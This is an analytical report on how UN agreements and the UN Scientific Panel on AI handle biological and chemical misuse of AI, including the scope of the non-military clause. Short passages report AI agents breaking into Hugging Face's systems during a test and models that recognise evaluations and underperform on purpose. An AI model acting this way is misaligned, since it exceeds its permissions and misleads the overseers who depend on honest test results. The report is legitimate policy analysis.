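Many people had a chance to ask for language on biosecurity or catastrophic misuse. The open call for contributions in April 2023 drew more than 400 submissions on behalf of over 6,000 entities, according to UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a presentation to the UN's committee on science and technology.

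Some groups that followed the talks concentrated on human rights. Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) praised the draft for treating human rights as a principle that runs through every objective. In July, civil society organisations raised concerns about human rights and internet governance in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). They also complained that the third revision was not public, which made it hard for anyone outside government to see what had been cut.

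These two documents don't show what the other contributors wanted, and some of them may well have raised biosecurity. If they did, they had no visible success. The AI objective did not mention biological or chemical weapons in any of the four drafts, so governments had no such passage to delete in September.

### Three explanations for the silence

The Compact is largely a development agreement. Governments described it as "development-oriented" and invited UN bodies to help carry it out, including those for telecommunications, trade, development, education and human rights. The South Centre (2024), an organisation of developing countries, read the zero draft as extending an older agenda on internet governance to rights-based governance of AI and to development cooperation. This focus on development explains why jobs, languages and access to computing power get so much space, but it is a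 less convincing reason for leaving out biological misuse altogether. The Compact covers child sexual abuse, hate speech and disinformation, none of which is primarily a development problem, and the Sustainable Development Goals themselves include early warning of health risks and action against terrorism.

Objections to military subjects clearly affected the text. The non-military limit applied to only a few phrases in June but to the whole Compact in July, when the references to humanitarian law and international peace and security also disappeared. Somebody must have asked for these changes, although the drafts do not show who. But the changes came too late to explain why the text omits biological and chemical weapons, because the May draft had no non-military limit and did not mention those weapons either. At most, the limit discouraged governments from adding them later.

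The most persuasive explanation is the division of labour with the rest of the Pact. ITU's *WSIS Process follow-up on the Summit of the Future Outcome Documents* lists international peace and security as one of the Pact's themes, and science, technology and digital cooperation as another. The Compact's negotiators could reasonably assume that colleagues were dealing with weapons. The timing also fits, since the Pact's draft of 14 May expressed concern about malicious use of AI by non-State actors, and the Compact's draft of the next day no longer contained the general statement on misuse.

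However, the arrangement failed in September, when governments dropped the Pact's separate action on the misuse of digital technologies and AI. By then the Compact had no general language on misuse to replace it. Each text could be sensible on its own, and both could still leave out a civilian product that helps someone make a weapon.

Compromise also weakened the language. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports criticism that successive revisions became vaguer to win broad agreement. This criticism fits the change from safety standards and risk management to "sharing best practices", which hardly any government would oppose.

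### What the review could reopen

Governments agreed to hold a high-level review of the Compact during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. They will assess progress and identify "emerging opportunities and challenges for global digital cooperation". Biological misuse of AI would qualify as a challenge, so a government could raise it there without first changing the Compact.

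Data collection for the Secretary-General's progress report has begun, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*. The President of the General Assembly is due to appoint two co-facilitators between September 2026 and September 2027 to lead consultations on how the meeting will work.

Those consultations may also decide how much the review covers. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, contrasts a narrow review, which would assess only the Compact's own paragraphs, with a wide one, which would also assess other arrangements for governing technology. A narrow review would probably miss biological misuse, because the Compact has no paragraph on it. A wide one could include the network of AI safety institutes and their tests for dangerous abilities.

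Schoemaker, who works at the United Nations University, also suggests that countries review one another's performance, as they already do on human rights. He does not apply the idea to weapons, but governments could use such reviews, which would not need a treaty or inspectors, to compare how they require AI companies to test for biological and chemical risks.

The review could also restore some of what was lost during drafting, such as support for common safety standards. Removing the non-military limit would be much harder and is probably unnecessary, because governments could agree that preventing the criminal misuse of civilian AI falls within the non-military domain.

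The review of the Compact might not produce an agreed text. The zero draft provided for reviews every two years from the General Assembly's 80th session, each with a negotiated declaration. The adopted Compact provides for one meeting and does not require a declaration.

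## The resolution that created the Panel and excluded military matters

In the Compact, governments promised a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue about how to govern it, but left the details for later. The UN General Assembly settled those details on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. Spain had co-led the negotiations, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs took the consensus as a sign of broad international support in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025).

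The resolution does not contain the words "weapon", "biological", "chemical" or "misuse". But its preamble limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters, and how much either body can do about AI and biological or chemical weapons depends on what that limit means.

### The Panel's members and reports

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the first 40 have their main jobs at large American technology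 companies.

Governments took several drafts to agree on this method of selection. The zero draft of March 2025 proposed two committees, one of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and one of 40 advisers elected by the Assembly. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the plan of 15 May, under which a separate 20-person committee would have chosen all 40 members. In every version, the main qualification was expertise in AI and related fields. The adopted resolution reserves no seat for a specialist in biosecurity or arms control, though the Panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

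The Panel must produce one report a year and may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, had asked for such a restriction because it thought the zero draft might let the Panel do its own research (ICC, 2025). The Panel can therefore compare published experiments on biological uplift, such as the trial with 153 novices, but it has no mandate to run one or to test a new model.

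The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could report that a certain safeguard makes chatbots less useful to poisoners, for instance, but could not tell governments to require it.

The thematic briefs are the closest the Panel has to an early-warning system. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations in February, had proposed that the Panel carry out horizon scanning and give early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies. Governments left this out of the resolution, but the resolution does not prevent the Panel from publishing a brief soon after a worrying development. The first brief, published on 21 September 2026, concerned AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test at OpenAI that summer, according to the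 United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel could respond to a new biological design tool in the same way.

### The Dialogue's meetings and results

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside a UN conference that is already taking place. The programme includes a plenary for governments and other interested groups, a presentation of the Panel's annual report, and thematic discussions. Governments listed seven subjects:

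- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI;
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- compatibility between different approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

A delegate could most easily raise biological misuse under the first subject, or under the last one because of the risks of downloadable models. The list begins with "including", so the Dialogue's two co-chairs may also choose a topic that isn't on it.

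The Dialogue has no power to adopt rules. Its co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, which governments do not negotiate. The resolution provides for a slightly stronger result in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for use in the review of the Compact.

Governments had considered more formal results. The draft of 24 June 2025 provided for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the draft of 17 July provided for negotiations on a declaration. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* presented the planned negotiations as the main substantive change in the July draft. By August, "common understandings" had replaced the declaration. These could still cover AI and biological weapons if governments accept that the subject is non-military.

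### What the non-military clause says

Governments state this limit in the first paragraph of the preamble, where they recall the Pact and the Compact. They limit the resolution and the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain", and add that these "do not refer to" AI "for military purposes".

The exclusion of military matters appears in the preamble of resolution 79/325 but not in any of its 12 numbered paragraphs. A preamble normally gives background, while the numbered paragraphs contain the decisions, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion is only a guide to reading those paragraphs. That argument would probably fail, because the wording is explicit and the Panel itself accepts the exclusion as a limit on its mandate.

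The clause has two parts, "domain" and "purposes", and governments defined neither. "Domain" could refer to who built an AI system, who uses it, or the setting in which they use it. "Purposes" refers to what the user wants to achieve. For most systems, both parts give the same answer. Targeting software for an army is clearly military and a language tutor is clearly civilian, however the terms are read. The answers can differ when a government's weapons designers use an ordinary commercial chatbot, because the system is civilian but the purpose is military. The second part appears to exclude that use even if the first does not.

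An act does not have a military purpose just because it involves a weapon. Poisoning a business partner with a toxic chemical is a crime but not a military operation. If governments had wanted to keep the Panel away from weapons altogether, they could have excluded weapons by name.

The phrase "do not refer to" is also odd, because it suits a document, but governments applied it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. Taken literally, it would forbid the Panel even to mention military AI, including in a sentence explaining that a civilian tool also had military uses. The drafting history suggests that the phrase is left over from an earlier version, in which the limit applied only to the resolution.

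### Where the wording came from

Governments had already excluded military matters from two resolutions on AI in 2024. The first was *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted that March as resolution 78/265. The United States led it with the backing of more than 120 countries, according to IISD. The resolution covered only AI systems "in the non-military domain".

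In the same text, they recognised that malicious use of AI could "compound threats from malicious actors" and encouraged users and outsiders to report misuse. They evidently thought that a text with a non-military scope could still address people who use AI to do harm. This precedent supports a narrow reading of the 2025 clause, under which the Panel may still examine ordinary criminal misuse.

China proposed the second text, and China Daily (2024) reported more than 140 co-sponsors. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024). The resolution states that it focuses on building AI capacity in "the non-military domain" and "does not touch" AI developed or used for military purposes. Both halves of the 2025 clause come from this passage. Like the American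 text, the resolution recognises risks from the malicious use of AI.

Negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue began in January 2025, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Neither the elements paper nor the numbered paragraphs of the zero draft excluded military matters. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the exclusion only when describing the Compact. In the third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the co-facilitators applied the exclusion to the resolution itself, in nearly the same words as the Chinese text. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* treated this change as a clarification.

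The fourth revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) substantively tightened the restriction to civilian AI. The co-facilitators extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and replaced "focuses on" with "limited to". These changes leave the two bodies much less room to look at military questions that come up than a resolution that only focuses on civilian AI would.

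| Date | Text | What the non-military limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 | The AI systems the resolution covers |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 | The resolution |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | The whole Compact |
| 28 February 2025 | Elements paper | No limit |
| 19 March 2025 | Zero draft | No limit in the numbered paragraphs |
| 4 June 2025 | Second revision | The Compact only |
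| 24 June 2025 | Third revision | The resolution |
| 17 July 2025 | Fourth revision | The resolution and the activities of both bodies |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Same |

These texts do not give a reason for the limit or show which governments asked for it, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Habit probably played a part, since the United States and China had each sponsored a resolution with a non-military limit, and diplomats find it easier to repeat accepted wording than to defend removing it.

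Governments had also set up a separate discussion of military AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The August 2025 clause uses similar wording to exclude the military domain, which suggests that governments wanted to keep the two discussions separate.

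Negotiators may have left terms such as "military" undefined because they were under pressure to reach agreement and already divided over the Panel's independence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". He is discussing the Panel's working procedures, not the military limit. He says developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the Panel, which richer countries firmly opposed.

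### How the Panel reads the clause

The Panel interpreted the clause in July 2026, in section 4.2 of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its members quoted the clause as their reason for not addressing military applications of AI or lethal autonomous weapons. They wrote that the clause also puts the risks from malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside the mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

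The words "to the extent that" make this a partial exclusion. On the same page, the members listed malicious use of these technologies by non-State actors among the subjects on which the evidence is still too weak for firm conclusions. They would probably not have listed it if they thought they were forbidden to study it. The Panel therefore seems to exclude armed forces from its mandate but not terrorists or lone attackers.

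The Panel's members did not say where the border lies, and their wording is looser than the Assembly's. The Assembly excluded AI "for military purposes", which depends on how the AI is used. The Panel excluded risks that "concern" the military domain, and many risks do so in some way. For example, a terrorist attack may have soldiers among its victims, or army doctors may treat the civilians it injures. If the Panel read "concern" that broadly, it would give up subjects that the Assembly had left open to it.

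The members could replace this interpretation with a more precise one in a later report without asking the Assembly to change the resolution. The current report represents their broad consensus, though they need not endorse every sentence, and it does not state the official view of the UN.

### Five cases

The Panel may study lone attackers' use of public chatbots, because the chatbot is a civilian product, the attacker belongs to no armed force, and murder is not a military purpose. The Panel's list of evidence gaps includes attackers of this kind. The Panel could examine how much chatbots help beginners, how well safeguards work, and whether the published studies are good enough to support any conclusion.

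The Panel may study how a terrorist group with State backing could use civilian AI, but it is unclear whether the Panel may also study the State's part. Backing can range from funding to military command. A group that receives money but makes its own decisions still looks like a non-State actor. If military officers direct the work, the group is in effect carrying out a military project, which the clause excluding military matters probably rules out.

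The Panel would often be unable to tell which of these it was looking at. Governments hide their support for terrorists, and accusations about it are usually disputed, so 40 scientists working from published research could not settle the matter. But they could avoid the problem by asking what an AI system adds to the abilities of a group with a given amount of money, equipment and training, because the answer would not depend on who had paid.

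A State's secret weapons programme is the clearest exclusion. A government that uses AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon for its armed forces has a military purpose, even if it employs civilian scientists and pays for an ordinary commercial model. Programmes outside the armed forces are somewhat less clear. A security service might want a poison to kill a dissident abroad, and that killing would be an act of State but not obviously a military one. The Panel could argue that the clause does not cover it, but would have to expect at least one government to object.

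Military laboratories develop vaccines, detectors and treatments to protect soldiers from biological and chemical attack. AI used for this work serves a military purpose, although a defensive one, so the Panel probably may not assess it. The rule is less clear once the results leave the laboratory. A detector designed for troops may end up in an underground station, and a published paper on a vaccine is part of the existing research that the Panel is supposed to synthesise. The Panel's members could reasonably use such a paper when writing about public health, but the clause excluding military matters does not confirm that they may.

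The Panel may study **a civilian biological design tool open to anyone**, including how it could help someone design a harmful molecule. University researchers or a company built the tool for medicine or basic science, and open AI models are among the Dialogue's listed subjects. But military laboratories can use it too. The Panel could describe what the tool can do and how easily users can remove its safeguards, but it could not assess what an army might do with it.

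In these cases, the clause restricts what the Panel may say about users much more than what it may say about AI systems. A model's ability to solve a biology problem does not depend on who is asking, so the Panel can still use most studies of dangerous abilities. The Panel would find it harder to compare threats. Governments can hire skilled biologists and equip them well, so a report that covered only private attackers might leave out some of the users who could do the most with design tools.

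### The clause and the weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) draw the line differently. Under their general-purpose criterion, legality depends on the intended use of an agent or chemical, whether the user is military or civilian. Article I of the BWC allows work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", which includes protective work by armed forces. The CWC goes further and expressly permits some military uses of chemicals, provided that they do not depend on the chemicals' toxic properties as a method of warfare.

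| Case | May the Panel study it? | Position under the BWC and the CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker with a public chatbot | Yes | Governments must act to prevent the attacker from making the weapon |
| Terrorist group with State backing | The group's use of AI, yes; the State's part, unclear | Same, and the State must not assist |
| State's secret weapons programme | No | Forbidden |
| Defence laboratory's protective research | Probably not | Permitted, in suitable types and quantities |
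| Open civilian design tool | Yes, except for military uses | The tool is not a weapon, but nobody may use it to make one |

The Panel's mandate therefore depends on whether a matter is military, whereas the weapons treaties distinguish between prohibited and permitted purposes. The clause excludes both a defence laboratory's lawful vaccine research and a secret, unlawful weapons programme. The Panel may study both a medical design tool and a terrorist's attempt to misuse it.

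The clause excluding military matters is not necessarily a mistake, since it only determines which experts should write about a subject, whereas the treaties govern what people may do. But dividing military from civilian matters suits biological and chemical weapons poorly, for the same reason that the treaties' drafters chose a test of purpose.

### The case for the clause

Supporters of the military exclusion can point out that governments which disagree on much else about AI created a scientific body and an annual meeting without a vote. Countries with large military AI programmes had an obvious reason to oppose the resolution if the Panel could have examined those programmes. The exclusion was plausibly necessary for consensus, but nobody can prove that these countries would otherwise have blocked the resolution, since the early drafts had no such limit and the reasons for adding one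 are not public.

The clause also leaves military AI to people who specialise in it. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* reports that governments and civil society groups discussed the subject at informal UN exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. That summer the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a centre on AI, peace and security. Its head, Robin Geiss, told reporters in October that all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). These countries are apparently willing to discuss military AI in a disarmament setting.

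UNIDIR also announced an initiative on the misuse of AI by non-state armed groups. Geiss said such groups already used AI for planning, operations and logistics. He did not mention biological or chemical weapons in the remarks that ABC News published.

The exclusion can also be defended on practical grounds. The Panel works from existing research, and governments do not publish research on their secret weapons programmes. Without the clause, the Panel's members would still have had little reliable material on these programmes, and might have damaged their reputation by speculating.

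### The case against the clause

ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, had objected to the division between military and civilian AI before the Panel existed. In *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, its response to resolution 78/265, it pointed out that there was no standard for telling the two apart, especially in dual-use systems. It also argued that rules on safe and trustworthy AI should apply to military systems at least as much as to civilian ones. The first point is the more important one for biological and chemical weapons, and governments did not address it in the 2025 resolution.

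The lack of a standard matters because some uses of AI could fall outside both discussions. Suppose that a government's weapons scientists use a commercial design tool. Governments excluded AI in the civilian domain from resolution 79/239 and AI for military purposes from resolution 79/325. Diplomats in the first discussion could sincerely believe that the case belongs to the second because the tool is civilian, while those in the second could believe that it belongs to the first because the purpose is military.

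Open models cause a similar difficulty. SIPRI found that releasing highly capable general-purpose models could affect how countries compete to develop military technology. The Panel may study the benefits of open models and the danger of criminal misuse, but it may not be able to study their effect on military competition. Governments could therefore receive an assessment of openness that omits a major consideration.

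The vague mandate also gives the Panel's members a reason to be cautious. A government that disliked a finding on biological weapons could complain that the members had exceeded their mandate, and the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Compact. Members might therefore prefer to avoid borderline subjects, though there is no evidence yet that they have done so for this reason.

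The case against the exclusion is strongest for State-backed weapons work. The clause does not prevent the Panel from doing its job on private misuse of civilian AI, the more common worry about chatbots, though a broad reading of "concern military domain" could hinder that work more than the clause itself.

### When governments could clarify it

The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The members could use it to state that their mandate covers criminal and terrorist misuse of civilian AI, whatever weapon is involved. They also said in July 2026 that they were ready to take on new tasks from member States, so a government could ask them for a brief on biological design tools.

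When the Assembly reviews the Compact, which is due by September 2028, governments could keep the exclusion of military AI and add a sentence to make clear that it does not cover private misuse. The Panel's first members will still be in office, since their terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Leila Minkara on the website of the UN information centre in Washington.

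## What the Panel's first report says, and how the Geneva Dialogue received it

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026. They met for the first time on 3 March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and released a Preliminary Report on 1 July. Five days later they presented it in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Apart from a note on the limits of their mandate, they dealt with biological and chemical misuse in two sentences and one word in a list.

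### The vote on the members

Governments had created the Panel without a vote, but the United States insisted on one for the appointments. The Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to keep to its core missions, including international peace and security, and not to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Preventing biological and chemical attacks is part of international peace and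 security, so UN work on the subject would fit the missions she listed, though evidently not if done by these two bodies.

Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one expert on the list, who was nominated by Russia. Its representative said that the expert had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading State-owned bank, which could be a conflict of interest.

Other delegations said what they wanted from the Panel. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked for AI governance that includes developing countries fairly. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Such procedures matter for a subject like biological misuse, on which informed people disagree. But the UN's account of the meeting contains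 no remark about weapons or the malicious use of AI.

### The members and their fields

The Secretary-General chose the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They represent 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Minkara notes that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

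The United Nations' Preliminary Report sorts the Panel members' disciplines into core technical AI; applied AI; safety and infrastructure; and AI policy, ethics and impact. It doesn't list biosecurity, chemistry or arms control. Some members may have worked in these fields, since the report gives only their names and countries, without biographies. But the Assembly appointed them for their expertise in AI, not for their ability to judge laboratory studies of viruses or toxic chemicals.

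A few members have relevant experience. Bilal Mateen of Pakistan is the first author of a study, cited in the report, of an AI system that supports clinical decisions in primary healthcare. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany were senior advisers to its 2026 edition, which has a section on biological and chemical risks. These three knew where to find a detailed treatment of the subject, although their work on the review does not make them biosecurity specialists.

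### Every mention of biological and chemical misuse

| Place in the Preliminary Report | What it covers | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | "Biotechnology", fifth of six areas in which novices might misuse AI | None |
| Section 3.4, in a box on cyber capabilities | Possible help for private actors with "biological or other threats" | A 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report |
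| Section 4.1, on evidence gaps | Malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-State actors | None |
| Section 4.2, on the mandate | The same technologies in the military domain, which the Panel excludes | Resolution 79/325 |

In the executive summary, the Panel warned that AI's abilities were improving faster than ways to manage the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". As an example, it wrote that novices might use AI maliciously in fraud, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), cybersecurity, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. Of these, biotechnology could most plausibly kill a very large number of people, but the Panel gave it no more weight than fraud.

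The body of the Preliminary Report adds very little to the executive summary on this point. The word "biotechnology" appears only once more, in section 3.1, where the members expected AI to converge in the long term with other technologies such as quantum computing. That passage does not mention misuse.

The cyber box runs over two pages and is about AI models that find flaws in software, including one that discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Near the end, in a sentence that is easy to miss, the members wrote that "recent evaluation standards" show risks extending into physical security, including possible help for private actors in the proliferation of biological or other threats. They cited a 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which is a review of other people's research, not an evaluation standard. The full 2026 edition,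 also in their reference list, has a section on biological and chemical risks that would have been a better source.

The most important passage is in the list of evidence gaps, subjects on which the Panel could not yet draw confident conclusions. The Panel wrote that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold for developing and deploying bioengineered agents", and that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately created pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

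The claim about expertise is stronger than the public evidence. The members did not name any of the studies, and none of the 386 references in the Preliminary Report has biological or chemical weapons in its title. The references also omit the trial with 153 novices, published in February 2026, whose main result does not support the claim. A more cautious statement would have been easy to support.

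By contrast, the statement that the extent of the risk is poorly understood is accurate and useful. It acknowledges the problem more clearly than any other of these UN texts since the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023, and it is more specific than that report's warning about weapons of mass destruction. It identifies non-State actors as the possible attackers, expertise as the barrier that AI might lower, and a pandemic as the worst outcome.

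Chemical misuse gets even less coverage. This list item's heading includes chemical technologies, but the sentence under it is about bioengineered agents and pandemics. The item gives governments no information on whether chatbots make poisonings or chemical attacks easier.

### Findings that apply without mentioning weapons

Several other parts of the report bear on biological and chemical misuse, although the members discussed them in connection with other risks.

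The Panel's members were more direct about downloadable models than the Advisory Body had been. A table in section 2.2 rates how well developers can limit misuse of their models. The rating is "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models, which stay under the company's control, and "almost none" for models that anyone can download, because other people can retrain them for malicious purposes. In section 2.4, the members add that the producers of downloadable models can neither monitor how people use them nor intervene. This would also apply if somebody wanted help with a pathogen, but the members' examples were malware and threats to national infrastructure.

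The Preliminary Report also criticised safety testing. The companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The report compared this unfavourably with the independent assessment of medicines and aircraft. It also warned that some models can recognise a test and might deliberately do badly on it, which would make a dangerous model look safe. It cited the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which rely on such tests, but did not mention that the frameworks set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

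The report also finds that AI models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. As an example of misuse in this context, the Panel's members cite a scam on mobile-money platforms in East Africa. Safeguards against dangerous scientific requests might have the same weakness, and a country whose languages developers rarely test would have good reason to ask the Panel about it.

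The report is almost entirely positive about AI in science. The members pointed out that over 3 million researchers use AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, and that the system has sped up work on medicines and vaccines. They also reported that automated laboratories run by AI had collected data on new materials more than ten times as fast. None of these passages includes a warning about misuse. The one on automated laboratories should have, because untrained attackers lack practical laboratory skill, among other things, and a machine that carries out experiments could eventually supply some of it. The Advisory Body's 2024 report had the same omission.

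Sections 2.7 and 2.8, on disinformation and human rights, contain nothing on weapons of mass destruction. Section 2.6, on AI agents, covers cyberattacks and influence operations. It ends with an appeal not to build systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm", but the members meant agents that act without a person who can be held responsible.

### Seven pages in the International AI Safety Report

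Bengio and colleagues published the International AI Safety Report 2026 in February, five months before the Preliminary Report. The Safety Report has a seven-page section on biological and chemical risks, in a chapter on malicious use that also covers crime, manipulation and cyberattacks. It also lists the subject among seven key developments at the front of the report.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Preliminary Report of the UN Panel |
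|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About a year, including planning | Three months |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members under two co-chairs |
| Outside review | Subject experts, government nominees, companies and civil society | Wider consultation planned for later reports |
| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in general |
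| Biological and chemical misuse | A section of seven pages | Two sentences and a word |
| Who decides on the text | The writers, with final responsibility resting with the chair | Broad consensus of the members |

The Panel's members also made a firmer claim than Bengio and colleagues, though the Panel's report has much less on the subject and gives no source for the claim. The Panel's members wrote that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed, whereas Bengio and colleagues based their key development on AI companies' inability to rule out meaningful help to novices.

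Outside experts also read early drafts of the Safety Report and could correct mistakes before it came out. Later reviewers included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and RAND, an American research institute. The UN was among the organisations that nominated people to the report's advisory panel. The Preliminary Report does not describe a comparable outside review. If a biosecurity specialist had read its passage on evidence gaps, they would probably have asked which studies the Scientific Panel's members meant.

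### Why the Panel wrote so little

The exclusion of military matters is a poor explanation, because the Panel does not seem to apply it to non-State actors. The members also wrote at length about cyberattacks, which both armed forces and criminals carry out.

Consensus is a more plausible obstacle. Forty people from 37 countries had to agree broadly on the text, whereas the Safety Report could be published despite a reviewer's objection. But the members did agree on some alarming statements. They wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents would follow instructions, and that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking.

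The Panel's members could also describe a dispute without settling it, since their mandate is to document disagreements as well as agreement. They did this well on economics. The Preliminary Report contrasts a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years with a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold. It also compares American data, which show falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, with Danish data that show almost no effect. The members could have treated biological misuse the same way, by contrasting the novice trial with the companies' decisions to add safeguards.

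Lack of time certainly limited the report. The members had three months, during which they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They called the report preliminary and wrote that they had concentrated on some of the most pressing issues. They still covered cyber capabilities, using figures from as recently as April and May 2026. A paragraph on biological and chemical risks would have taken less work, because their co-chair had just overseen seven pages on the subject.

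The UN Panel's members may have left biological weapons to the 2026 Safety Report to avoid repeating it. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed that report to emerging risks, dropping topics such as bias, privacy and environmental damage, partly to complement the Panel's work. However, the Panel's members did not direct readers to the report's section on biological weapons, and they covered cyberattacks and loss of control even though the Safety Report has sections on both.

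The members' own expertise explains more. Many of the report's stronger passages draw on members' research. Anna Korhonen of Finland co-wrote the main source on how AI neglects most of the world's languages, and Sonia Livingstone of the United Kingdom wrote or co-wrote several of the sources on children. A full-page box on why chatbots produce fluent but false text comes from an article that Schölkopf co-wrote. As far as the references show, no member had similar expertise in biological or chemical misuse. With 40 authors and a short deadline, a subject outside every member's field could easily end up as one item in a list of gaps.

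This explanation is partly speculative, because the Panel has not published a record of its drafting discussions. But the gap would be relatively easy to fill with outside experts, without waiting for new members in 2029.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired it and had prepared it through six months of consultations with governments and others. The ITU reported that Tammsaar hoped it would be "AI's San Francisco moment", referring to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. He also called for safety by design and meaningful human oversight.

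Most of the world's governments sent representatives, though attendance counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 participants and 170 countries.

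The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the Panel an hour to present its report after the opening ceremony. Governments then had two hours for high-level statements, and companies, researchers and civil society groups had one. The title of both sessions was about harnessing AI's benefits for all. Thematic discussions began that afternoon with sessions on AI's opportunities and on the gaps between countries. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* explains that the co-chairs had planned four themes and had invited governments and others to help chair the discussions. The theme of safe AI was the natural place to raise biological misuse.

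CUTS International's *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026) called the Panel's presentation a central highlight of the opening day. The presentation's main message was that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

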